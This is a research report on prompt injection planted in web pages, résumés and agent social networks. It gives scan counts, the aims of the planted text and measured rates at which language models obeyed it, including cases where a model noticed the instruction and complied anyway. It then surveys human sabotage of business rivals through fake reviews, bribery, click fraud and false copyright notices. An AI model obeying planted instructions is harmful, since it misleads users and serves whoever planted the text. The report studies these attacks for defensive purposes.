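The researchers searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. That half covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They also queried Censys and Shodan, which scan the internet for connected machines and can find pages that no other site links to.

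A matching phrase proves little, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases. The researchers reviewed the matches, some individually and some in groups with the same structure, and kept only text that served as an instruction to an AI system. They confirmed 15,387 of the 31,206 matches. The confirmed matches were on 11,722 pages across 2,042 hosts. More than half of the matches in Common Crawl were false positives.

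Common Crawl had 9,676 affected pages, or one in 124,000. They were on only 285 hosts, or one host in 87,000. Dividing all the affected pages, including those from the two scanning services, by 1.2 billion gives a rate of about one in 100,000. That rate is slightly too high because the scanning services returned only pages that already matched a phrase.

A few people can produce large counts. One host had 2,180 instances. The researchers grouped texts that differed by only a few words into 363 templates, and 54 of these account for 95 percent of all instances. A single template, which asks for the same phrase to be repeated forever, appears on 1,018 hosts, half of the total. That looks more like shared software, or one owner with many machines, than a thousand people acting independently, although the researchers found no evidence of coordination.

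Much of the planted text had been online for some time. Where the Internet Archive had an older copy of an affected Common Crawl page, the text was already there three months earlier in 93 percent of cases and a year earlier in 66 percent. But when the researchers revisited pages in January 2026, about a third of the instances written into page elements had gone, in some cases because a listing had expired. A count taken on one day will miss a lot of such short-lived text, and planted reviews or marketplace listings could disappear just as quickly.

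### What the text asks for

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the instances by aim. The percentages are calculated from their counts.

| Aim | Instances | Share of all instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 58% | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 27% | 1,795 |
| Exposing AI systems that pose as people | 3,096 | 20% | 245 |
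| Unclear | 2,632 | 17% | 121 |
| Improving a reputation | 1,521 | 10% | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 0.1% | 10 |

The shares add up to 132 percent because one instance can have several aims. For example, an artist's website may forbid AI companies to use the pictures and also tell their crawlers to produce gibberish.

That overlap makes disruption, the largest category, hard to interpret. Khodayari and colleagues class it as offensive, but they also found that about 80 percent of all instances were in material published by the site's own operator. An operator who tells AI models to output nonsense may only want to spoil the copies of the site that AI companies take.

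Most of the openly defensive text harms no third party. Site owners use it to control their own material, for example by telling AI systems not to reuse a biography or train on a song. Some job advertisements and sign-up forms contain instructions that make an AI system reveal itself when it fills them in. An applicant may be rejected as a result, but the applicant is the one using the system, not a third party. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, opens with a note that AI agents should not obey the examples in it.

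The mix of planted text found online has changed somewhat since 2024, when researchers at the security company Kaspersky published a survey on Securelist. They used search engines and the company's collections of scam pages and emails to select just under a thousand pages containing phrases typical of injections. The genuine injections promoted job applicants, advertised products, protested against AI, or taunted suspected bots on social media. The researchers found no scam page or spam email that used planted text maliciously, but Unit 42 and Zscaler have since found scam sites that do.

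### Almost all of it is self-promotion

The 1,521 reputation instances fall into five overlapping groups, all of which serve whoever planted the text. The aims are to promote content or a product (1,040), make the AI system cite a source (542), get a positive review (502), gain links to a website (346) and promote a job candidate (48).

One of two partial exceptions is a published example that instructs a hiring system to give a candidate full marks and take points off all the others. The researchers don't say whether any of the other 47 instances do the same. The example names nobody, but whoever wrote it went further than seeking a high rank, by trying to make the system score other applicants lower than it otherwise would.

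The other, larger exception is a single website with 541 instances, more than a third of the reputation total, of text instructing AI systems to treat its pages as the authority on their subject and to trust no other source. The text also names no competitor, but it could harm every other publisher on the subject. Text with a similar aim worked against a laboratory's official website in the 2024 experiment by Nestaas and colleagues.

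Another template, with 1,262 instances on one host, contains an instruction for the AI system to send its user to a different website. The published table doesn't identify the destination, so the site owner may be harmlessly directing readers to his own new address, or he may be diverting them from another business.

Much of the text in the 1,521 reputation results is repeated, so the number of hosts, 139, is a better basis for estimating how often people attack their rivals. None of the 139 hosts did, but if they were a random sample, the true share among sites that plant reputation text could still be as high as about 2 percent. An isolated attack could also have been counted under a broader category, as the instruction to mark down other candidates was.

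### Cases with an identifiable target

The closest thing to an attack on a named opponent is the case of Matthew Elliott, the Connecticut litigant whose filings included instructions for any AI system to agree with him. He was suing New York Bariatric Group, as Koebler reported in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (2026). He didn't need to tell an AI system to reject the company's case, because whatever helps one side of a lawsuit hurts the other. Someone working for the court noticed something odd about the documents, and the judge said the court doesn't process filings with AI, so there was no AI system there for the text to influence.

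Fraudsters have chosen particular companies to imitate. Unit 42 found a page posing as the official site of the betting brand 1win, with text meant to make AI systems recommend it as the only trustworthy source. The fake DeBank site that Zscaler found worked in much the same way. The main victims are probably the cheated customers, but the real companies may also lose business. These sites are the clearest evidence of planted text being used against specific companies, though the fraudsters aim to use the companies' names rather than to damage the companies.

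Ordinary businesses seem not to name their rivals in planted text. Unit 42 describes a spa in Costa Rica whose website contained a request for a glowing review, including made-up claims about how it compared with other spas. In *AI Recommendation Poisoning*, Reflectiz reports finding planted prompts behind buttons on marketing pages, including pages where a company compares itself with its competitors. The harmful ones are instructions for an assistant to remember the company as a trusted source, like those from the 31 companies that Microsoft (2026) identified. Reflectiz sells website security, so it benefits if the problem looks serious, but its description fits Microsoft's.

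Unit 42's best-known case has a different kind of target. In December 2025, its researchers reported a web page advertising "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 separate attempts to get an AI ad-checking system to approve it. The people at risk were shoppers, who had no part in the check and would see the advertisement only if it passed. Unit 42 believes this was the first reported attempt of its kind, and says it knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a real checking system.

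### How often models obey

Khodayari and colleagues picked 100 different instructions planted on the web and tested whether models would follow them. They asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing the instructions, giving each model every page in four formats. The models followed the planted text in 81 of the 5,200 trials, or 1.6 percent.

When the researchers stripped a page down to plain text, models complied with the planted instruction 3.9 percent of the time on average, and the smallest models reached 8 percent. When they kept the page's structure, the average was between 0.2 and 1.1 percent, depending on the format. They attribute the difference to signs in the structure that the instruction was hidden from readers or set apart from the article, whereas in plain text it looks like any other sentence.

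They warn that the rates for two of the structured formats are low partly because some pages were too long for some models to process. With the complete server response, 26 percent of trials ended in an error, but leaving those trials out would raise the compliance rate only from about 0.2 to 0.3 percent.

The two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, pointed out the planted text in 25 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the small models. In six trials, a model identified the planted instruction and followed it anyway.

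These rates are far below the 42 to 69 percent that Wang, Li and colleagues measured with shopping agents. Their tasks and models were different, and they wrote their text for a particular kind of agent doing a particular job, while most planted text on the web is addressed to any AI system that reads it. Low compliance with crude text is therefore weak evidence that a careful attacker would fail. The average could also understate the risk from promotional text, because the 100 instructions had many different aims. A model asked for a summary can easily tell that a string of random numbers is the wrong answer, but requested praise may blend into the summary.

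### Is it increasing?

In April 2026, Google published a scan of Common Crawl, which adds two to three billion pages a month. Google's researchers searched for phrases typical of prompt injection, had Gemini judge the intent of each match, and then checked them by hand. They found pranks, requests to add context to summaries, attempts to promote one business over others, text meant to keep AI agents away, and a few attempts to steal data or delete a user's files. Most of the text was unsophisticated and seemed to come from individual site owners who were experimenting or joking.

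Google found 32 percent more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands. The increase is also little evidence about competition between businesses, because Google's post labels only data theft and destruction "malicious" and puts promotion in a separate category. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* lists search manipulation among the malicious uses, but that seems to be the outlet's own grouping.

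Google's post describes an elaborate piece of promotional text that appeared to have been generated by an automated search marketing tool. This detail matters more for honest sellers. If such tools make planted text a standard feature, many businesses could adopt it without knowing how it works, and the number of cases could rise quickly.

*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, a post by Sewani for the security company Forcepoint, described ten live cases in the same week. According to Help Net Security, some were attempts at payment fraud, and Forcepoint took the reuse of templates across several sites as a sign of organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues also found heavy reuse but did not draw that conclusion. Text is easy to copy, and people repeating a popular joke would produce the same pattern.

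In the data Unit 42's products collect, the most common aims of planted text were producing irrelevant output (28.6 percent), destroying data (14.2 percent) and getting past AI moderation (9.5 percent). Security products encounter more dangerous sites than a general crawl does, which may explain why destructive text ranks so high. Unit 42 published shares instead of counts, so these figures don't show how common any of this text is.

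### What these searches miss

Google notes that Common Crawl leaves out most social media, along with other sites that require a login or forbid crawling, so it would also miss any marketplace with either restriction. Khodayari and colleagues found only 1.4 percent of instances in comments and other user contributions. A crawl with few reviews can't show how often people plant text in them, though reviews would give a rival the easiest access to a competitor's customers.

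Planted text is far more common on Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents, than in Common Crawl. *When Agents Talk* (2026) examined 228,684 Moltbook posts and classed 18 percent as toxic, manipulative or malicious. That category is broad, but a single campaign to make agents upvote and follow produced nearly 1,900 posts within a few hours, including 1,018 in one minute. Those posts alone are about 0.8 percent of the posts examined, roughly a thousand times the share of affected pages in Common Crawl.

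Web crawls also miss private documents such as résumés. In the hireEZ study, about 1 percent of résumés contained hidden text and about one in 1,400 contained an instruction, nearly 90 times the rate on web pages. This is what one would expect if people plant text where they have something to gain and believe an AI system will read it. Most web pages meet neither condition, so the average rate for the web is a poor guide to how common instructions are in tenders, grant applications, insurance claims or marketplace listings.

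The choice of search phrases also limits the results. Many of the phrases Khodayari and colleagues used were direct commands to replace the AI system's task, so the search could hardly have found anything else. This weakens their conclusion that attackers prefer direct commands to subtle persuasion, which they base on their finding that 99 percent of the instances try to replace the task outright. They acknowledge that the search may have missed disguised text and text in languages other than English, and they describe their count as a lower bound.

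These scans search for phrases that give commands, so none of them would count a false claim that a competitor's kettle leaks. Such claims are probably a greater threat to most sellers than planted instructions.

Broader searches also pick up harmless text. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) looked for any language that might prompt another agent to act, and found it in 7,173 of 39,026 posts, or 18 percent. Agents there routinely share instructions, so this figure includes much harmless advice. Most matches in Google's early searches were likewise educational material. To separate attacks from advice, someone has to judge who wrote the text, what they wanted and whether they had any right to ask for it, which is slow work across billions of pages.

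### Rare or unseen?

Openly worded instructions to AI systems are rare on the public web. The scan by Khodayari and colleagues was large enough to establish this, and even if it missed nine cases in ten, only about one page in 12,000 would contain them. However, this rate does not measure how often people encounter the text. One page that AI systems read thousands of times can do more damage than a thousand unread pages, and the operators of the two scam sites that Zscaler found used search manipulation to make the sites rank higher in search results.

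Planted instructions against named rivals are probably rare on the public web too. Site owners could have attacked competitors with the same crude commands they used to praise themselves, but no published example shows one doing so. An attacker has more reason than a self-promoter to avoid obvious wording, because a named competitor might find the text and sue. But some people are careless, as the job applicants and the litigant show, so if such attacks were common, at least a few clumsy ones should have been found.

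The same reasoning doesn't extend to reviews, marketplace listings or private applications because, apart from the résumés, nobody has searched them on a comparable scale. It also doesn't extend to false claims, which the scans weren't designed to find. A marketplace could provide part of the missing evidence by searching its own reviews and listings, including deleted ones, and checking which seller each planted instruction would have helped or harmed.

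## What sabotage of reviews, marketplaces and advertising has looked like

The published scans found no clear case of planted text attacking a named competitor. But long before language models existed, businesses could hurt a competitor online by posting bad reviews, filing false complaints or running up its advertising bill. These methods relied on a website's software or staff to respond in a way that harmed the competitor. Economists have measured some of this sabotage statistically, and court papers describe some of it in detail.

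### Hotels with a rival next door

A traveller who avoids one hotel often books the one next door, so a hotelier can gain from a neighbour's bad reviews. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, looked for this kind of attack by comparing two websites, without trying to identify individual fake reviews. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked at least one night at the hotel through Expedia in the previous six months. To fake a review on Expedia, a hotelier had to book a room with a credit card.

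In October 2011 they collected the reviews of 2,931 hotels in mid-sized American cities. For each hotel they calculated

*D* = (share of one- and two-star reviews on TripAdvisor) − (share on Expedia)

They then compared *D* for hotels that had another hotel within half a kilometre and hotels that had none. Comparing the websites alone would have been misleading because TripAdvisor's reviewers are harsher, giving the average hotel one or two stars in 25 percent of reviews, against 15 percent on Expedia. Isolated hotels may also be better or worse than crowded ones, so comparing the hotels alone would have been misleading too. Neither problem would explain why hotels with neighbours did especially badly on the website where faking is easy.

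They did do worse there. Having a neighbour raised *D* by 1.9 percentage points on average, and the effect depended heavily on the kind of neighbour. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published estimates.

| Nearest competition | Extra share of one- and two-star reviews on TripAdvisor |
|---|---|
| Independent hotel with a small owner | 4.7 points |
| Chain hotel with a small owner | 3.0 points |
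| Independent hotel whose owner has several hotels | 2.2 points |
| Chain hotel whose owner has several hotels | 0.4 points |

The average hotel had 120 reviews on TripAdvisor, 30 of them one- or two-star. A neighbouring independent hotel with a small owner added about six more of these low ratings.

Mayzlin and colleagues explain the pattern by how much an owner stands to lose if caught. One company in their sample owned 41 hotels, so a fake review of a neighbour would have helped only one of them, but exposure could have hurt all 41. TripAdvisor had already removed reviews from an Irish group's other hotels as well after an executive at one hotel solicited favourable reviews. The evidence for this explanation is stronger for ownership than for independence. If having an independent neighbour made no difference, chance would still produce an estimate as large as theirs about one time in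 fifteen.

Differences in taste between TripAdvisor's and Expedia's users are unlikely to explain the results for neighbouring hotels. TripAdvisor's users would have to dislike hotels near an owner-run hotel more than Expedia's users do, yet guests usually can't tell who owns the hotel they are staying in, let alone the one next door. Taste is a more plausible explanation for the study's other main result, that independent hotels with small owners had about seven more five-star reviews than chain hotels with large owners, because TripAdvisor's users may prefer small independent hotels. When the researchers accounted for features such as a hotel's age and class, the estimates for independent hotels fell by roughly half, whereas most of the neighbour estimates stayed about the same or grew.

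Some of the checks gave weaker results. Counting only one-star reviews cut the effect of simply having a neighbour by about two thirds, and what remained could have been chance, though the neighbour's ownership still mattered. Replacing Expedia with Orbitz, another booking site, produced a similar pattern with some smaller effects. The results were also less clear among reviewers who had posted only once, where the crudest fakes would be expected. TripAdvisor may have deleted many of those fakes, since it let hotels contest suspicious reviews.

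The study can't measure the total number of fake reviews on TripAdvisor, because it only compares hotels that have more reason to expect an attack with hotels that have less. The researchers also lacked the data to measure lost bookings. They warn against assuming that every competitor gains from sabotage. For example, two books on the same subject may help each other's sales, because an interested reader may buy both.

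### Restaurants and Yelp's filter

Yelp uses an algorithm to filter out reviews it doesn't trust. In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Luca and Zervas (2016) treated these filtered reviews as a stand-in for fake ones. The algorithm had filtered out about 16 percent of the reviews of restaurants around Boston, and these tended to be more extreme than the rest, whether positive or negative.

When a restaurant faced more competition, it received more unfavourable reviews that looked suspicious. Restaurants seemed to post favourable reviews of themselves when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones, and chains did this less than independent restaurants.

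These results depend on the accuracy of the filter, which must catch some honest reviews and miss some skilful fakes. If it were stricter with bad reviews in areas crowded with restaurants, the same pattern would appear without any sabotage. Luca and Zervas therefore also examined businesses that a Yelp sting had caught trying to buy reviews. That evidence supports their findings about self-promotion but is of little use for studying attacks, since a business that buys praise hasn't necessarily harmed a particular competitor.

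The two studies have different weaknesses, since the restaurant study depends on a filter and the hotel study depends on two websites having similar users. In both, businesses with more competition nearby got more suspicious bad reviews, so together the studies support sabotage as an explanation more strongly than either does alone.

### Bad reviews for sale

Sellers can buy fake reviews instead of writing them. ZonWizard's *Amazon intensifies the war against fake reviews* reports that a website called SkitSolutionBD offered negative reviews of competitors and positive reviews of its customers' own products, and promised to replace any that were removed. ZonWizard, which publishes for Amazon sellers, doesn't say how many people bought the negative reviews. ABA Journal's *Amazon sues review-selling websites, alleging fake online reviews* confirms that Amazon sued the site. A US rule has banned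 buying and selling fake reviews since 2024.

Fake reviews are cheap. According to beBOLD Digital, an operation that Amazon sued in 2026 advertised reviews labelled as coming from verified buyers at $30 each, or $25 for orders of more than 100, and ratings without text from $18. At $30 each, the six extra bad reviews in the hotel study would cost $180. The sale of reviews with this label also suggests that requiring a purchase, as Expedia did, makes fake reviews more expensive but doesn't stop people from selling them.

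### Pay or get one star

Some people threaten businesses with bad reviews to get money. In November 2025 Google warned of scammers who flood a business's profile with fake one-star reviews and then demand payment to stop. On Amazon, some buyers threaten sellers with one star unless they receive a refund. A small seller might give in because Amazon may withdraw a seller's right to trade if negative feedback, refund claims and disputed card payments affect more than 1 percent of orders, according to PPC Land's *Amazon blocks UK seller's whole account 3 days after reinstating the listing* (2026). A seller with 300 orders in the relevant period reaches that limit with three unhappy customers, whether real or fake.

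Amazon's rules forbid sellers to pay a buyer to withhold a threatened bad rating, even if the buyer proposed the deal. Contesting the rating afterwards has also become harder since July 2025, when buyers became able to leave stars without a comment. Sellers can't use the normal appeal for these ratings. They can still report a violation, but that requires more evidence.

Neither kind of extortionist needs to be a competitor, and the reports don't show how many are. But a competitor could make the same threat, or carry it out without asking for anything.

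### Bribed staff at Amazon

The fullest public account of attacks on competing sellers comes from a criminal case. In September 2020, a grand jury in Seattle indicted six people, most of them consultants to independent sellers on Amazon's marketplace. In *Six indicted in connection with multi-million dollar scheme to bribe Amazon employees* (2020), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Washington said they had paid over $100,000 in bribes to at least ten Amazon employees and contractors since 2017.

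Much of the bribery helped the consultants' own clients. The insiders restored accounts that Amazon had suspended and products it had withdrawn, including dietary supplements that had prompted safety complaints. But they also suspended competitors' accounts and passed on information about their revenue, customers and suppliers. And they revealed enough about Amazon's algorithms for the consultants to flood competitors' products with false negative reviews.

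The indictment in *United States v. Rosenberg* (2020) describes attacks that the defendants called "takedowns". They replaced the text and pictures on a competitor's product page, in some cases with obscene images, to drive customers away and intimidate the seller. According to the indictment, the motives were to gain an advantage over the victims and "to settle other scores".

The press release values the unfair advantage at more than $100 million, but the indictment gives that figure as the total revenue of the suspended sellers and products after the insiders restored them. The indictment puts the competitive benefits in the tens of millions of dollars. Neither figure measures the sales that the attacked sellers lost.

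By September 2023, the court had sentenced all five American defendants, as the IRS reported in *Final two U.S. based defendants in Amazon bribery case sentenced* (2023).

| Defendant | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Hadis Nuhanovic | 20 months in prison, $100,000 forfeited |
| Joseph Nilsen | 18 months in prison, $20,000 fine |
| Rohit Kadimisetty | 10 months in prison, $50,000 fine |
| Ephraim Rosenberg | Probation with a year of home confinement, $100,000 fine |
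| Kristen Leccese | Probation with six months of home confinement, $4,000 fine |

The sixth defendant, Nishad Kunju, a former Amazon employee in India, was still a fugitive.

The heaviest sentences went to people who had attacked competitors. Nilsen had tampered with competitors' listings and reviews. Nuhanovic and others had filed a false intellectual-property complaint that got a competitor suspended, according to *Amazon seller and consultant sentenced to 20 months in prison* (2023). The IRS noted in *Brooklyn, NY, consultant for Amazon sellers sentenced to home detention and fine* (2023) that there was no evidence Rosenberg had attacked other sellers. But Leccese avoided prison even though she had manipulated reviews of competing products, so the attacks alone don't explain the sentences. Nuhanovic and Nilsen had also cheated on their taxes, and their restitution went to the IRS. The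 main charges concerned bribery, fraud and unauthorised access to computers, and sabotage was one of the things the defendants had bought with the bribes.

Amazon seems to have uncovered at least part of the scheme internally. The IRS says that Kadimisetty left in late 2018 after Amazon fired several of his contacts in India for misconduct. When the indictment came nearly two years later, Amazon (2020) said that it had supported a lengthy investigation. A seller would have seen that Amazon had suspended his account, but not that someone had paid an employee to do it. The defendants hid their involvement with encrypted messages, false names and payment accounts registered to other people.

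### Buying praise for a competitor

Amazon penalises sellers who buy fake positive reviews, so a seller can buy them for a competitor's products to get the competitor suspended, without having to bribe an employee. Josh Dzieza reported in The Verge, as quoted by The Big Picture (2018), that sellers came to regard this as more effective than buying positive reviews for themselves, and that the reviews worked best when they were obviously fake. In another passage, quoted by Longreads (2019), Dzieza says that sellers quickly find ways to use each of Amazon's crackdowns against one another.

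Newser's *Forget the Police. Amazon Court Is the One to Fear* uses Zac Plansky as its main example. He had six employees and sold millions of dollars' worth of weapons accessories on Amazon. Two weeks after he reported suspicious five-star reviews of a rifle scope as fake, Amazon accused him of manipulating reviews. He hired a consultant for $2,500 to help with his appeal.

Plansky reported the fake reviews, as an honest seller should, but that didn't protect him. Amazon couldn't easily tell whether he was responsible, because fake reviews look the same whoever paid for them, and a guilty seller could also report his own to look innocent.

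The appeal process made things worse for innocent sellers. To get his account back, a suspended seller may have to submit a "plan of action" explaining what caused the misconduct and how he has fixed it, according to the indictment in the bribery case. An innocent seller can either deny the misconduct and risk staying suspended, or admit to something he didn't do.

It is unclear how often this happens. The claim that buying praise for competitors works best comes from sellers and from consultants who earn their living from suspensions.

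### Customers who may be competitors

More recent complaints describe competitors who pose as customers. In mid-2026, according to PPC Land, a British seller wrote on Amazon's forum that a competitor had got his account suspended in under three weeks. He said a small group of buyers placed orders, demanded refunds and left one-star feedback, then claimed his goods were counterfeit. Amazon suspended the product, accepted his invoices and put it back on sale. More orders and bad ratings followed, and Amazon suspended his whole account three days after restoring the product.

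He believed the buyers were having his goods sent on to the competitor's customers. If so, the competitor was recovering part of the cost of the attack.

An Amazon representative suggested instead that Amazon could have been checking whether the seller had written permission to sell the product, which some brands require even when invoices show that it is genuine. This would explain without any sabotage why the product was restored and the seller suspended, although false complaints could still have started the review. The representative also admitted being almost unable to help with problems caused by buyers, because of limited access to information about them. The seller had spent hours documenting links between the competitor and the accounts, then sent his evidence to senior managers, but five days later he had received no reply. PPC Land found no public resolution.

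Another seller says she was able to identify her attacker. In *Fake review*, a discussion on Amazon's European forum, she writes that the owner of a competing company bought her product and reported it as inauthentic, after which Amazon automatically suspended the listing. By her account, the competitor ordered under her own name, to an address that matched her company's, and Amazon's support staff confirmed who had made the report. This account is also unverified, but it shows how much identifying an attacker may depend on the attacker's carelessness, since an order under a friend's name and address would have looked like any other.

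### Clicking on a rival's advertisements

Advertisers on search engines usually pay for each click on their advertisement, up to a daily budget. Once the budget runs out, the advertisement disappears until the next day. Someone can therefore waste a competitor's money and stop its advertisement from appearing by clicking on it repeatedly. If a kettle maker pays $4 a click and has a daily budget of $200, its advertisement disappears after 50 clicks and another company's moves up.

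In June 2009, Microsoft filed a lawsuit in Seattle accusing three people of generating clicks on other companies' advertisements for car insurance and for services connected with the game *World of Warcraft*. The clicks allegedly used up those companies' budgets, so the defendants' own advertisements rose in the results. Insurance advertisers had noticed the unusual traffic and complained. Microsoft sought at least $750,000 in damages. Other advertisers have since sued competitors themselves over similar conduct.

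There is no reliable figure for how common this is. Competitors are only one source of click fraud, which means clicks by people or programs with no interest in what the advertisement offers. Many of these clicks come from owners of websites that carry advertisements, because they earn a share of the price. Estimates of the total differ widely, and the best known came from companies with a stake in the answer. Google said in 2007 that it discarded less than 10 percent of clicks as invalid before billing anyone, and that the invalid clicks it found only after advertisers complained came to about 0.02 percent. Click Forensics, which sold protection against click fraud, published rates of roughly 14 to 22 percent between 2006 and 2010. The companies also counted different things, since advertisers weren't charged for most of the clicks Google discarded.

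Alexander Tuzhilin, a professor at New York University, independently reviewed Google's system in 2006 as part of a settlement between Google and advertisers. He found Google's efforts reasonable but didn't produce a rate of his own, and he explained that nobody can reliably determine the intention behind a click. For example, a competitor who clicks once and leaves looks like a shopper who didn't like the price.

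Refunds cover only part of the damage. Google doesn't charge for clicks that its filters catch, and it credits advertisers for invalid clicks it discovers later. The kettle maker in the example might get its $200 back, but it would still have lost the customers who searched that afternoon and saw only other companies' kettles.

### Links meant to do harm

Search engines treat a link to a page partly as a recommendation, so some website owners buy links to improve their ranking. In April 2012 Google began ranking websites lower if they had many bought links. Since anyone can link to any page, an attacker could in principle buy links to a competitor's website so that the competitor appears to have bought them, as sellers did with fake praise on Amazon.

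Google used to tell website owners on its help pages that a competitor could do almost nothing to harm their ranking. In 2012 it changed the text to say that it worked hard to prevent such harm, and that October it introduced a tool for disowning unwanted links. In 2016 it changed its algorithm to discount most bad links instead of lowering the whole website's ranking.

People who work in search marketing still disagree about whether these attacks succeed. Those who think so point to cases like one in spring 2012, when members of a marketing forum aimed large numbers of bad links at two websites and both fell in the rankings. But Google was changing its algorithm in the same weeks, and websites that nobody had attacked fell too. Gary Illyes of Google later said he had looked at hundreds of suspected attacks and found none in which the links were the real reason for the website's fall.

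Google can see data that outsiders can't, but it also has a reason to discourage people from using bad links to lower another website's ranking. Many of those who warn about such links sell a service to remove them. The attack was plausible between 2012 and 2016, when bad links could lower a whole website's ranking, but there is little public evidence that it works on an established website now. A business whose ranking falls for some other reason can still lose time and money checking links.

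### False copyright notices

In November 2023 Google sued two people in Vietnam, Nguyen Van Duc and Pham Van Thien, for getting competitors' pages removed from its search results with false copyright complaints. The complaints relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that protects a search engine from liability for linking to infringing pages if it removes the links promptly when a copyright holder complains. Google therefore risks liability if it ignores a genuine notice, while most of the loss from accepting a false one falls on the page's owner.

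The defendants appeared to be connected with websites that sold printed T-shirts, and their notices targeted other sellers, according to the complaint, as quoted in Techdirt's *Google Sues Over Bogus, Anti-Competitive DMCA Takedowns*. They used at least 65 Google accounts. Many of the notices were sent under the names of large companies or celebrities, and one about a T-shirt was sent under Amazon's name, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Sues Group Over Fraudulent Copyright Takedown Requests* (2023).

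In its complaint, Google (2023) said it had identified false notices against more than 117,000 web addresses and suspected that notices against over half a million more were also false. Google's law firm, Lex Lumina, wrote that the scheme had removed over 100,000 businesses' websites and cost millions of dollars. The figure of 100,000 businesses is almost certainly wrong, because one shop can have thousands of addresses, one for each T-shirt it sells.

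The scheme was large, but easy to miss among the other takedown requests Google receives. MediaPost's *Google Files Charges On Fraudulent Takedown Requests* gives a total of more than 600 million addresses in takedown requests. The 117,000 that Google had identified are about one in 5,000 of these.

Google won an injunction in 2024 against two people in Vietnam over false DMCA notices, according to Techdirt's *Vietnamese Duo Hit With Injunction After 117,000 Bogus DMCA Claims* (2024). Techdirt also complains that the part of the law meant to punish false notices has no real force. The American injunction may have little effect on the two, who can open new accounts under other names, and it does not restore the sales that other T-shirt sellers lost while their pages were missing.

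### How the cases compare

The table leaves out hostile links because it is unclear whether they did any damage. Two of its rows are based on the targets' own accounts.

| Case | Attacker and target | Known cost to the attacker | How it came to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad hotel reviews | Probably small owners and the hotel next door | Unknown, but anyone could post | Researchers compared two websites | Nothing for any particular hotel |
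| Amazon bribery | Consultants and sellers on the same marketplace | Over $100,000 in bribes, only partly for attacks | Amazon and federal investigators | Prison for three, probation for two |
| Fake praise for Plansky | Presumably a competing seller | Unknown | Plansky noticed the reviews | Amazon accused Plansky |
| False customers in Britain | Allegedly a seller competing on price | Refundable orders | The seller traced the buyers | Amazon suspended the seller |
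| Clicks on advertisements | Advertisers in the same line of business | Unknown | Other advertisers complained | Microsoft sued |
| Copyright notices | T-shirt sellers and other T-shirt sellers | Time and 65 accounts | Google traced the notices | An injunction |

In nearly every case, the attacker and the target sold much the same thing to the same customers. In the hotel study, even a neighboring chain hotel with a large owner made little difference. The bribery case is a partial exception, because consultants carried out attacks for clients, sometimes to settle grudges.

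Most of the attacks also cost little compared with the trouble they caused. The bribes were expensive, but they also bought restored accounts and confidential information. An attacker who only wanted a competitor suspended could achieve that with a false complaint. The competitor then lost sales while it collected invoices, hired a consultant or waited for weeks.

Punishment depended heavily on whether the attacker had also wronged the company that ran the system. The people who went to prison had bribed Amazon's staff. Microsoft sued attackers who clicked on advertisements, and Google sued attackers who filed copyright notices. When the only victim was another seller, that seller usually had to investigate alone, and in two cases was penalised instead of the attacker.

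These cases are a biased sample of sabotage, because an attack is more likely to become public if it is large, careless or expensive for a company that can afford to sue. Filing thousands of false notices leaves more traces than filing three. The typical undiscovered attack is therefore probably smaller and cheaper than those in the table, and aimed at one competitor instead of hundreds. The sellers' complaints are biased differently, because a seller who lost his account for good reasons may still blame a competitor. The hotel and restaurant studies avoid both problems because they don't depend on anyone getting caught or complaining, but they can't identify individual attackers.

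This record makes the lack of known planted-text attacks on named competitors less reassuring. Researchers found the pattern in hotel reviews only by comparing places where attacks were easy and profitable with places where they weren't. Reading the reviews one at a time would not have revealed it. A marketplace could run a similar test on its AI product summaries by checking whether sellers with a close competitor fare worse when the AI system reads text that anyone can post than when it reads only text from confirmed buyers.

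## When harming a rival pays

The history of fake reviews and false complaints suggests a simple argument that attacks through planted text will become common:

1. Harming a rival brings the attacker a gain.
2. Planting text is cheap.
3. It works often enough.
4. The attacker is seldom caught.

All four premises are partly true, but whether they add up to a reason to attack depends on the amounts involved.

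### The attacker's calculation

An attack pays on average when

*s* × *G* > *C* + *d* × *P*

- *s* is the chance of success. An AI system has to read the text and act on it, and the target has to lose business as a result.
- *G* is the profit that a success brings the attacker, which may be much less than the target loses.
- *C* is the cost of trying, including accounts, purchases and concealment. The attacker pays it whether or not he succeeds.
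- *d* is the chance that someone identifies the attacker and penalises him. Finding the text isn't enough.
- *P* is the penalty, such as damages, a suspended account or retaliation by the target.

The earlier rule for deterring cheats is a special case of this condition, where an attempt costs nothing and always succeeds unless someone finds it.

Economists use a more general version. In *Sabotage in Contests*, a survey by Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), a contestant's expected payoff is the loser's prize, plus the chance of winning times the difference between the winner's and loser's prizes, minus the cost of his efforts. That cost includes sabotage, hiding it and any punishment. He adds sabotage until the cost of a little more equals the gain from it.

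The four premises concern *G*, *C*, *s* and *d*, but not the penalty for being caught. An attacker who is seldom caught may still hold back if the penalty would ruin him.

### Who gets the rival's customers

People can gain by harming a rival. Chowdhury and Gürtler recount how John H. Patterson, who owned the National Cash Register Company, sent out special salesmen in the 1890s who followed competitors' salesmen from shop to shop and persuaded customers to cancel the orders they had just placed. Those customers were then free to buy from Patterson later.

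But customers driven away from a rival may buy from someone other than the attacker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten equal sellers offer kettles, and planted text makes AI assistants disparage one seller, who loses 50 sales. If those customers divide equally among the other nine sellers, the attacker gains about 5.6 sales, and the eight bystanders share the other 44 without paying or risking anything. With only two sellers, the attacker would gain all 50. If he instead promotes his own kettle in the ten-seller market and draws 5 sales from each of his nine rivals, he gains 45.

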